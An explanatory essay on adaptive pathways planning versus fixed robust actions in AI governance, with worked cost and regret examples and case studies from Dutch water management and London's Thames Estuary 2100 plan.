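# Adaptive Pathways and Trigger-Based Policies Compared with Fixed Robust Actions in AI Governance

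## What fixed, robust and adaptive plans are

A government that cannot predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop can plan for it in two broad ways. It can take a fixed robust action, which it chooses once because the results look acceptable in most or all plausible futures. Or it can adopt an adaptive plan, which combines some immediate actions with indicators to watch and changes of course prepared in advance. Dutch water planners developed adaptive planning most fully, and AI companies later included a simpler form of it in their safety policies.

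Safeguards against biological weapons illustrate the choice. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's commentary on the larger report of that name, says that major AI developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A legislature that wanted to turn this practice into law could require the safeguards today for every frontier model (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), or require them only once a model reaches a stated result on a test. A blanket requirement burdens developers and users even if no model would ever have been dangerous. A test-based requirement avoids that burden while models stay below the threshold, but it protects people only if the test detects the danger and developers can install the safeguards before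 someone does harm.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together the scientific evidence on such risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report series calls the legislature's difficulty the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for sufficient evidence and intervene too late. An adaptive plan is one way to respond. The legislature decides today which evidence will count and what will follow if that evidence appears.

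### Deep uncertainty

Planners call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. It arises when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are, according to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, an explainer from RAND, the American research institution where several of the methods below began. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all of these features. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) observes that there is no agreed single trajectory for AI progress through 2030. People also disagree about whether a given safeguard would stop a determined attacker, and about how much delay to useful products they would accept in return for lower risk.

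*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* counts a situation as deeply uncertain when decisions follow one another over time and interact with the system they are meant to steer. For example, a law that attaches duties to a test score may change how developers train and test their models, so a forecast made before the law may not hold after it.

Walker distinguishes several levels of uncertainty. At the milder levels, a planner can describe the future statistically, with a forecast and a confidence interval. At the next level, the planner can list plausible futures but cannot assign them probabilities. Walker reserves "deep" for the level beyond that, where planners know only that they do not know. RAND's looser wording would cover both of the last two levels. The difference matters because a planner can check a fixed action against every future on a list, but not against futures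 nobody has imagined.

Planners traditionally agree on the most likely future and choose the best plan for it. Suppose the legislature accepts a forecast that models will be able to help novices build biological weapons in five years, and times its law accordingly. If models gain this ability in two years, the public goes three years without protection, and if they gain it in ten, developers bear five years of costs before the law is needed. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) repeats an earlier comparison of such planning to dancing on the top of a needle. Walker warns that such plans can deteriorate very quickly when events deviate even slightly from the forecast.

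Forecast-based policies also have a political drawback. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they fail through either overconfidence or gridlock, because parties who dispute the forecast cannot agree on a plan that rests on it. Those parties can still disclose what each would do if evidence of harm appeared. This makes conditional plans very attractive in AI, where someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for decades might accept the same rule for responding to a test result.

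### Static and dynamic robustness

In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013) reviewed planning methods that try not to rely on a single forecast, and listed four ways to deal with deep uncertainty. Resistance means planning for the worst case. Resilience means making sure the system can recover quickly whatever happens. Static robustness means reducing vulnerability across the largest possible range of conditions. Dynamic robustness means planning to change over time in case conditions change. A fixed robust action aims for static robustness, while an adaptive plan aims for dynamic robustness.

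Walker, who helped develop adaptive planning, prefers dynamic robustness for the deepest uncertainty, arguing that fixed policies are likely to fail in a rapidly changing world. The argument assumes, as the 2015 paper states, that new information will probably resolve the uncertainties over time. That seems safe for sea levels, which planners can measure every year, but the most convincing information about a biological attack aided by an AI model might be the attack itself. Adaptive planning has an advantage only where useful information arrives before the harm and leaves time to act on it.

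In practice the two kinds of robustness overlap. In the adaptive planning that Walker describes, planners start with a basic plan and immediately strengthen it with hedging actions and other measures that increase its static robustness. They then add monitoring and prepared responses. If none of those responses fits what happens, they reassess the whole plan. A recent AI proposal has a similar mixture. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prioritise measures to avoid strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course the technology takes. They also want to maximise decision-makers' long-term options.

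Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, is a systematic way to search for robust plans of either kind. Analysts first build a simulation model that connects actions to consequences. They run a candidate policy through a large set of scenarios and look for the combinations of conditions in which it misses its goals. They then change the policy or add actions that hedge against those conditions, and test further candidates in the same way. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they plot how each policy would perform depending on how likely the troublesome scenarios are. A legislature could learn how high the odds of dangerous models arriving within two years must be for one law to beat another, without having to settle what those odds are. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions.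 Mengesha recommends the method for frontier AI, where its main requirement is a credible model of how actions lead to consequences, though such a model is harder to build for an industry than for a river.

### The working parts of an adaptive plan

The table below sets out the basic vocabulary, with the biological-weapons law as the example throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
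| Signpost | A quantity or event that planners monitor to see whether the plan must change | How much a model helps novices with the steps towards a biological weapon |
| Trigger | The value of a signpost at which a prepared response is to begin | The test score above which the law requires safeguards |
| Adaptation tipping point | The conditions under which an action stops meeting its stated objective | Models become so capable that the existing filters no longer keep the risk acceptable |
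| Lead time | The time from the crossing of the trigger to the response being in force | Eight months between the test result and working safeguards |
| Missed alarm | A trigger that stays silent, or fires too late, when danger is real | A model scores below the line but gives novices real help |
| False alarm | A trigger that fires when danger is not real | A model scores above the line by reciting textbook facts of no practical use |
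| Regret | The gap between the result of the chosen option and the best result available in the future that came about | The cost of safeguards on models that turn out to be harmless |

A tipping point is when the current action fails, and a trigger is the point chosen for starting to replace it. Haasnoot and colleagues describe the two as similar, since both mark the moment for a new action. The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time. If safeguards take eight months to install and models reach the tipping point six months after they cross the trigger, the public has no adequate protection for two months, even though the test worked and everyone kept their promises. The date of the tipping point, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's sell-by date, varies with the scenario. They consider a rough estimate good enough, for example 50 years on average,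 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms allow harm to accumulate undetected. If a legislature responds to several false alarms by raising the threshold, a missed alarm becomes more likely.

Regret can be used to compare a fixed action with an adaptive one. An option's regret in a given future is its cost in that future minus the lowest cost of any option in that future. As an invented example, suppose safeguards cost 10 and prevent all harm, testing costs 1, and a dangerous model without safeguards does harm worth 100. Each cell shows the cost, with the regret in parentheses.

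| Option | Danger, test detects it | Danger, test misses it | No danger, test silent | No danger, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards now | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Safeguards if the trigger fires | 11 (1) | 101 (91) | 1 (1) | 11 (11) |
| No safeguards | 100 (90) | 100 (90) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

A common rule, dating to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the test never errs, the adaptive option is much better by this rule, with a maximum regret of 1 against 10 for safeguards now. If false alarms are possible, its maximum rises to 11, nearly level with safeguards now. If missed alarms are possible, it rises to 91, slightly worse than having no safeguards at all. The rule ignores how rare a missed alarm might be, so it heavily penalises any plan that relies on a test. Another old rule, which compares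 only the worst cost of each option, favours safeguards now even with a perfect test, because their worst cost is 10 against 11 for the adaptive option. Which plan counts as more robust therefore depends partly on the measure, so a claim of robustness means little unless the measure is stated.

### Where the idea came from

Haasnoot and colleagues trace adaptive planning to the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments and keep learning from the results. Environmental managers were applying similar ideas by the 1970s. In the same decade, the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed judging a strategy's robustness by its flexibility, meaning the options it keeps open.

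David Collingridge applied the argument to new technologies in 1980. He argued that because nobody knows the side effects of a technology still under development, decision-makers should prefer decisions they can correct later, monitor the effects extensively and stay flexible. For AI, this advice weighs against irreversible steps such as releasing a model for download. A developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas it can add a filter at any time to a model it keeps on its own servers.

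Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND published in 1993, supplied many of the practical methods for adaptive planning. Planners take an existing plan, identify the assumptions it depends on, and choose signposts that would show when one of them is failing. Walker and colleagues trace all the approaches in their review to this method. In 2001 Walker and two co-authors outlined adaptive policymaking, which covers the design of a whole plan, including triggers and the responses to them, but offers less guidance on the order of actions. To address this, Haasnoot and colleagues combined it in 2013 with a Dutch technique for drawing pathways, in which a new action starts when the previous one no longer meets the objective. By then planners had produced adaptive plans for the Thames Estuary and were preparing others for New York and the Rhine delta, and researchers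 had tried the approach on airports and road pricing.

The field is now called decision making under deep uncertainty. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of concepts, methods and tools for decisions where there are substantial limits on what anyone knows or can know. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert expects some transformation of society to be inevitable and to surprise both experts and decision-makers. Lempert argues that under those conditions, advice that rests on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert's alternative is for experts to use several models, keep learning and work out robust solutions together with the people concerned. This approach combines robustness and learning but leaves open how much of each a particular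 decision needs.

### The comparison between them

Fixed actions and adaptive plans are both meant to be robust, but they can fail in different ways. A fixed action can fail in futures that its designers left out or misjudged. An adaptive plan can cope with some of those futures, but it can also fail if a signpost is poor, a trigger is set in the wrong place, the response needs more lead time than the warning gives, or the responsible people do not carry it out. The choice between them for a given decision depends on whether an adaptive plan still gives acceptable results in more plausible futures than the best fixed action does, after accounting for these failures and the cost of monitoring.

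Real events rarely show directly whether one planning method is better than another, because a country cannot run two competing AI policies on itself at once. Haasnoot and colleagues quote a warning from Dewar's 1993 report that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method's worth unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They therefore tested their own method in what they call a virtual world, by applying it on paper to a real decision the Dutch government faced about the Rhine delta.

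## How an adaptive pathways plan is built

Haasnoot and colleagues tried out a method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways on the Rhine delta. Planners who use it first work out the conditions under which an action will fail, then estimate when those conditions might arrive. The Dutch adopted this order after a new generation of climate scenarios forced them to change regulations and update existing plans (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*). If a dike stops being adequate at one metre of sea-level rise, a new forecast changes the estimated date of failure but not the rest of the analysis.

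### The eight design steps

The method has ten steps. Planners design the plan in the first eight, then put it into effect and monitor the results. The table shows the inputs and outputs of each design step.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | Facts about the area, objectives, constraints and the main uncertainties, including doubts about data and models | A definition of success, with indicators and targets |
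| 2. Analyse the problem | The definition of success, and scenarios of what would happen without new policies | The gaps between objectives and likely results, with the threats and opportunities behind them |
| 3. Identify actions | The threats and opportunities | A wide range of possible actions |
| 4. Evaluate the actions | Each action's effects in each scenario | A scorecard, a sell-by date for each action, and a shorter list without the ineffective ones |
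| 5. Assemble pathways | The promising actions and their sell-by dates | A map of the logical sequences that achieve success |
| 6. Select preferred pathways | The map and the values of different groups | Two to four pathways that suit different outlooks |
| 7. Prepare for surprises | The preferred pathways and the ways each could go wrong | Actions to keep each pathway on course, with signposts and triggers |
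| 8. Write the plan | All the earlier results | Actions to take now, actions that keep later options open, and a monitoring system |

Planners may go through steps 3 to 5 several times. After evaluating an action, they check whether it removed the threat it targeted and whether it created a new one, and they may go back to look for more actions. The scenarios describe how conditions develop over time, including natural variation such as a run of dry summers. This lets planners see when an action fails, whereas a scenario for the year 2100 alone could only show that it had failed by then.

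The first step constrains all the others because a sequence appears on the map only if it meets the definition of success. Planners therefore need numerical targets. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes choose to keep targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an action works. They suggest testing several numerical versions of a target and showing policymakers how the results differ. If the legislature considering a biological-weapons law promised only to keep the risk "acceptable", nobody could say how capable a model must be before the existing filters count as inadequate.

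### Actions for now and responses for later

Adaptive policymaking, one of the two older methods behind the pathways approach, has four types of immediate action and four types of triggered response. The invented examples below apply these types to the biological-weapons law.

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate actions** | | |
| Mitigating | Reduce a likely bad effect of the plan | Give verified biologists access to answers that the filters would block |
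| Hedging | Spread or reduce a bad effect that is uncertain | Make DNA suppliers screen orders, in case the test misses a dangerous model |
| Seizing | Use an opportunity that is likely to arise | Build the official test on tests that developers already run |
| Shaping | Make failure less likely or success more likely | Pay for research on better filters |
| **Triggered responses** | | |
| Defensive | Clarify or protect the plan without changing it | Publish guidance when developers dispute which models the law covers |
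| Corrective | Adjust the plan | Tighten the filters when users find ways round them |
| Capitalizing | Exploit an opportunity to improve the plan | Extend safeguards to more models when they become cheap |
| Reassessment | Start again when critical assumptions have clearly failed | Rethink the law when anyone can download a dangerous model |

Planners can address many weaknesses either by hedging now or by monitoring and acting later. Lawmakers who worry that the test will miss a dangerous model can require DNA screening today, or they can watch for signs of missed dangers and add the screening if they see some. Haasnoot and colleagues note that adaptive policymaking gives no explicit guidance on which to choose. Their own method helps by putting approximate dates on actions, but it has no rule for this choice either. Planners have to judge what the hedge would cost and how much warning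 they would get without it.

### Reading a pathways map

The map from step 5 looks like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each action has its own line. A line ends where the action reaches its tipping point, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another action.

Haasnoot and colleagues explain the idea with an invented map that covers 100 years. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners then have four options:

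- Action A meets the targets for the whole century in every climate scenario.
- Action B reaches its tipping point within about five years, and planners must then move to A, C or D.
- Action C lasts the whole century except in one scenario, called X, where planners must move to A, B or D.
- Action D, like A, meets the targets for the whole century in every scenario.

A and D are fixed robust actions. A planner who picks A after four years never has to change course again, so the method includes fixed actions among its options and does not assume that adapting is better. Every route on the map meets the targets, so planners choose between them using the scorecard, which rates each of the nine possible pathways on relative cost, effect on the targets and side effects.

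If A costs only slightly more than C, most planners would choose A and stop worrying about scenario X. If A costs five times as much, C looks attractive, provided that planners can recognise scenario X early enough to switch. B makes sense only if it is cheap and five more years are likely to bring useful information or a better option. In the biological-weapons example, safeguards on every frontier model resemble A. A law that at first requires only testing resembles C, because it is sufficient unless models become dangerous, at which point the country has to switch to something stronger.

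Most transfers have a lead time, although the map shows them as instantaneous. If the lead time is long, planners may have to decide to leave C years before anyone can tell whether scenario X is happening.

### The IJsselmeer case

The IJsselmeer is a large Dutch lake, fed by a branch of the Rhine and separated from the Wadden Sea by a dam. Large parts of the country draw on it in dry periods, but there is still not enough water for everyone, so the authorities share it out according to a list of priorities. In 2007 the government set up a commission on the future of the delta, and the resulting Delta Programme aimed to keep options open.

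Haasnoot and colleagues defined success as no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with shortages about as rare as at present, or once in 10 years. European Union directives added the target of not harming nature. The team used four national scenarios, which combined two climates with two courses of social and economic change. Across these scenarios, the sea would rise by 35 to 85 cm by 2100. The population would either fall from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million. Summer rainfall would increase slightly in the milder climate and fall by 19% in the warmer one. After comparing the scenarios with the targets, the team concluded that the country would need either more storage in the lake or less demand for its water.

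In step 3 they listed two actions against flooding and ten for water supply. To estimate the sell-by dates, they combined expert judgement and earlier studies with preliminary model results for 2050 and 2100, and assumed linear change. They had no model results for demand-reducing measures, so they worked out with the regional water boards how much lake water each measure would save. They estimated that the current plan would last about 30 years and that improvements to the existing system would add about 10. The table gives their estimates for the ten supply actions, with more plus signs for higher relative cost. Lake levels are in metres above or below the Dutch reference level.

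| Action | Sell-by date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake level vary more flexibly | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Manage regional water more efficiently | 2050–2070 | + |
| Lower the lake to −0.6 in dry periods, accepting obstacles to shipping | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 in spring and adapt infrastructure | 2070–2090 | + |
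| Lower the lake to −0.8 in dry periods and adapt infrastructure | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 in spring and adapt infrastructure | After 2100 | +++ |
| Change to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | ++ |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | + |

Some of these actions affect one another. If the government raised the lake's level as the sea rose, surplus water could still drain out by gravity and the extra storage would help in droughts, but shallow waters that certain species need would disappear. If it kept the lake at its present level and installed large pumps to prevent flooding, it would rule out the water-supply actions that depend on a higher lake.

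In drawing the map, the researchers removed sequences they considered illogical, including those that begin with one of the large actions, because such an action might turn out to be unnecessary and the government could still take it later. This is an argument against fixed robust actions, applied before any comparison of whole pathways. It is sound for a dike that the government can raise at any time, but weaker where delay makes an action more expensive or rules it out. Turning farmland over to other uses may be an exception even in the researchers' own table, since it lasts beyond 2100, has a low cost rating and, by their assessment, benefits nature. Someone who trusted those ratings might want to start with it at once, though a single plus sign is too crude a measure of what farmers would lose.

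For step 6, the researchers imagined three outlooks. People who favour strong government control preferred to manage the lake level and water use. People who put the environment and equality first preferred to change crops and land use. People who trust markets and technology preferred more efficient water use and hardier crops. The three preferred pathways overlapped at the start, and the researchers thought everyone could accept more efficient regional water use as the first action, which they call socially robust. Politicians will eventually have to choose between the pathways where they separate.

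The resulting plan is modest. The government would let the lake level vary more and help the regions use water more efficiently. The scenarios might eventually require a lake level of up to 1.5 metres, but not before about 2080, so for now the government would only restrict building in places that a higher lake would affect. It would also pay for research on hardier crops. When sluices and dams came up for maintenance, engineers could rebuild them to cope with a different lake level. The researchers also expected a dry year to increase public support for larger measures, so they wanted plans for these ready beforehand.

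The plan gives much less detail on triggers. The researchers suggest monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown on it, which change slowly and are easy to measure. They do not say how large a change should prompt the government to act, and they leave further signposts for the government, the water boards and farmers' representatives to agree on.

Haasnoot and colleagues call the case a first tentative test and say they made many simplifying assumptions. They had no model of the delta fast enough to run many sequences through many scenarios, and they say better sell-by dates would require one. They also found that the map works best with a single main objective, and that the real Delta Programme is more complicated because the pathways of different regions affect one another.

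Their most revealing correction was to the estimate that the current plan would last 30 years. Newer model results indicated that the pathways they had drawn would limit shortages to about one in 100 years, a much stricter standard than the one in 10 years they had defined as success. Under the looser standard, the current plan would last about 50 years. The government's deadline for acting moved by 20 years even though the climate scenarios had not changed. Two parties who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree by decades about when to act if they have not agreed on the target.

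The case shows that the steps can produce a coherent plan, and Dutch policymakers took great interest in it. The case did not test whether a fixed plan would have done better, but later modelling studies examined that question.

### How the Thames plan has changed

The pathways plan for London's flood defences has been in use for longer. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years, reports that the defences protect 1.42 million people. Walls and embankments line the river, and the Thames Barrier closes when a tide threatens to overtop the walls upstream of it.

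The plan sets the heights to which the agency must raise the defences but allows the dates to change. Officials monitor ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures. Every five years they check whether the estuary is changing as the plan assumed, and every ten years they review the whole plan. They can then move a deadline, revise a recommendation or switch to another pathway. Officials use the indicators to make these decisions on a schedule, so a change in an indicator does not automatically start construction.

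The first full review, which the agency completed in 2023, produced the changes below.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea had been rising at 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that these rates matched those in the original plan and gave no reason to change the 2070 date. The case for an earlier deadline upstream came from the number of barrier closures. The barrier becomes less reliable if it closes too often, because engineers have less time to maintain it, and the Environment Agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year. The agency's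 *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that higher walls upstream would let higher tides pass, so the barrier could stay open more often. On the pathways map, raising the walls postpones the barrier's sell-by date.

Brand and Haigh describe the projection tool that helped move the upstream deadline. It simulates many possible futures to estimate the minimum, average and maximum number of closures, accounting for sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles, river flow and better forecasting. If planners had compared only the measured sea level with their forecast, they would probably have left the date at 2065.

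The review also showed that the original plan had allowed too little lead time. The Environment Agency had expected planning for the downstream works to take five years but now expects it to take 10 to 15, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. To meet a 2040 deadline, planning must therefore begin by 2030 at the latest instead of 2035, even without allowing time for construction. The agency also brought the barrier decision forward to leave time for planning and approval. The new plan allows 30 years between that decision and the date when the new defences must work, up from 20 in the first plan.

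Waiting did bring useful information about the barrier. In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 it found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, and it began considering the others again. A government that had committed to either favourite in 2012 would have relied on a ranking the agency no longer supports. Keeping the choice open also takes work. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding the land that later defences will need among the agency's tasks until 2035.

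Some scientists think London is waiting too long. In *Before the flood*, a news feature reposted on e-mc2.gr, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. Another expert is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency raises the walls and takes other measures, but that is still short of 2070. The agency replies that it already plans for the higher official scenario of sea-level rise and will reassess the options by 2030.

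Recent news supports the critics. On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its main page on the plan. Eleven days later, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. Counted from the 2070 deadline, that means 2050, so a decision in 2040 would leave only ten years for the work. If a new barrier needs the 30 years that the current plan allows, the decision was due in 2020. Monitoring would then have detected the change too late for an orderly response, even though the main signpost moves by only a few millimetres a year.

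### The wider record

The Dutch Delta Programme included the IJsselmeer case in its guide to adaptive planning. The programme has a basis in law and long-term funding, and it intends to evaluate progress every six years. Even so, its planners have been cautious about exact tipping points. The 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues reports that some of the programme's maps show short-, medium- and long-term options instead, which is common where planners have little quantitative information. Participants in one mapping exercise still discovered that they had implicit preferences between widening rivers and raising dikes, and more options than they had imagined.

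New Zealand made pathways planning central to its national guidance on coastal hazards, and researchers there introduced officials to it through simulation games. Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues (2025) look back on a decade of this work in *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*. They credit it with progress in designing monitoring, signals and triggers, and in planning the gradual retreat of communities from threatened places. They also report that early action remains hard to achieve even though people know the likely impacts.

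To measure how far the approach had spread, the 2024 review started with 1,442 papers that cited any of three founding works and examined 238 of them closely. Two of its authors had helped develop the method. Of the 238 papers, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those case studies involved stakeholders, though the review cautions that this does not mean an adaptive plan followed. Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor. Only 13, about 5% of the 238, also set trigger values, usually so that a computer model could generate pathways.

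These figures count academic papers, so they may miss plans that governments wrote without publishing research. The review cites the Thames, the Delta Programme and New York as examples of actual monitoring. It also cites a separate assessment that found something like pathways planning in 8 of 61 coastal regions, mostly in richer parts of the world. It doesn't count completed plans, but says that few pathways "have been fully implemented globally". This is partly because a plan that runs to 2100 cannot be complete by 2024, but the reviewers also blame planning rules that assume a fixed plan, decision-makers who do not want to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits from building. There is thus good evidence that pathways maps help people see their options, but very little about what happens when a trigger fires.

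In a few places, mapping the pathways led people to favor a fixed action. Planners on New Zealand's Hutt River showed residents how they could spread flood protection over time. The residents asked instead for an early managed retreat to make room for the river, because the money was available now and might not be later, and because they thought it unfair to leave the affected households in uncertainty. In another case in the review, officials learned from a pathways exercise how uncertain sea-level rise was, then used that uncertainty to justify static measures. They had no experience with adaptive plans, saw legal obstacles and did not want to prescribe future actions they might be unable to enforce.

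## When adapting beats a fixed robust action

The Hutt River residents who asked for an early retreat gave up the chance to decide later because they judged that the drawbacks of waiting would outweigh the benefits. Economists have studied this trade-off as option value since the 1970s. Modellers have also compared adaptive and fixed plans in simulations, and the adaptive plans do not always perform better.

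### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. They considered land that a government could develop or leave wild. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wild land in the future.

Suppose a dam in a wild valley would bring benefits worth 100 if the government builds it now, or 90 if it builds in ten years. The untouched valley will be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, so it is worth 90 on average. If the government will never find out which, it should build now, since 100 is more than 90. But if ecologists will know the answer in ten years, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 160 or build the dam for 90 if the valley is worth 20. Waiting is then worth 125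 on average. Without the new information it would be worth only 90, so the chance to learn adds 35.

Economists call this extra 35 the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is zero if the ecologists learn nothing in ten years. It is also zero if someone else floods the valley before they report, because the government can no longer use their findings.

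Companies face a similar choice when they consider building a factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most investment spending is irreversible, but that firms can usually delay it until they know more about prices and costs. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gave the rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 book, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their option value relates to the environmental version.

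Option value can support regulation as well as delay. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict an activity that threatens irreversible damage. In the biological-weapons example, a legislature that postpones its law avoids imposing costs it cannot refund, but in the meantime a developer may release a dangerous model for download, which is also irreversible. Someone who argues for delay therefore has to show which loss is larger.

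Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's original conclusions change when a government can develop part of the land rather than only all or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But that case fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. They may prefer to develop some land now even though they would learn more by waiting.

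### A worked example

Quasi-option value assumes that the decision-maker will receive the information and read it correctly. Tests for dangerous AI abilities can be wrong, so a comparison of adaptive policies with fixed actions has to include test errors. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

A legislature can require safeguards now, which costs K = 10 and prevents all harm. Or it can pay m = 1 for testing and require safeguards only if the test signals danger. Late safeguards cost L = 12 because developers install them in a hurry. If models are dangerous and the safeguards do not arrive in time, the harm costs H = 200. Models become dangerous with probability p, in which case the legislature detects the danger and gets the safeguards working in time with probability s. If models do not become dangerous, the test gives a false alarm with probability f = 0.1.

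Acting now costs 10 in every future. The expected cost of the adaptive plan is:

m + p(sL + (1 − s)H) + (1 − p)fL

The legislature always pays for testing. If there is danger, it also either pays for late safeguards or bears the harm. If there is no danger, it pays for late safeguards only after a false alarm.

With s = 0.9, the formula gives an expected cost of 2.2 + 29.6p, so the adaptive plan is cheaper than acting now only if the probability of danger is below about 0.26. With s = 0.99, the expected cost falls to 2.2 + 12.68p, and the adaptive plan is cheaper up to a probability of about 0.615. If danger is less likely than about 1%, doing nothing is cheaper than either. Even if the test never erred, acting now would still be cheaper once the probability of danger passed 0.75, because the legislature would usually end up paying for both the tests and the more expensive late safeguards.

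Missed alarms matter much more than false ones in this example. Doubling the rate of false alarms lowers the break-even probability from 0.26 to 0.23, while doubling the rate of missed alarms lowers it to 0.16.

The break-even probability shows how far people can disagree about p and still choose the same plan. With s = 0.9, someone who puts the probability of danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both choose the adaptive plan. Someone who puts it at 50% should choose it only if s is at least about 0.975. Such groups may make more progress by discussing the quality of the test than by arguing again about the forecast. But s is uncertain too, because there are few real cases from which to estimate how often tests of AI models miss a danger.

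The regret rule does not use p. The table below compares only the two options and averages over the test's errors, whereas the earlier regret table treated each missed alarm as a separate future. The new table also shows what happens if the harm is ten times larger, or if the safeguards do harm worth 20 whenever the legislature imposes them, for example by slowing vaccine research.

| Case | s | Adaptive plan is cheaper if p is below | Maximum regret, acting now | Maximum regret, adaptive plan |
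|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
| Original figures | 0.99 | 0.615 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Harm of 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 7.8 | 201.8 |
| Harm of 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 22.9 |
| Safeguards do harm worth 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 25.8 | 19.8 |
| Safeguards do harm worth 20 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 25.8 | 4.7 |

With the original figures, minimising the maximum regret means acting now if the test catches 90% of dangers and choosing the adaptive plan if it catches 99%. The rule takes no probabilities as inputs, but with two options and two possible states of the world, it leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of danger. Someone confident that danger is unlikely therefore has a good reason to reject the rule here.

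When the harm is ten times larger, the adaptive plan needs a far better test. Its break-even probability at s = 0.99 is then about the same as at s = 0.9 with the smaller harm, because that probability depends mostly on the rate of missed alarms multiplied by the harm each one allows. If a catastrophe's harm were thousands of times the cost of the safeguards, no realistic test would be good enough to justify waiting on these grounds alone, unless the danger were very improbable.

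Safeguards that cause harm shift the answer the other way. At s = 0.9, side effects worth 20 are enough to reverse the result of the regret rule. A "precautionary" early action is therefore not necessarily the safer choice. For example, a rule that keeps useful models from doctors or security researchers can do serious harm.

### Climate and water simulations

In an early comparison, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes (1996) linked a climate model to an economic model to compare an adaptive strategy with two fixed ones (*When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*). The fixed "Do-a-Little" policy made no early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The fixed "Emissions-Stabilization" policy returned global emissions to about their 1990 level and held them there until the mid-twenty-first century. The adaptive strategy started with cuts between the two. It could then switch to cuts at least as fast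 as those under Emissions-Stabilization if climate damage rose, or the cost of cutting emissions fell, quickly enough.

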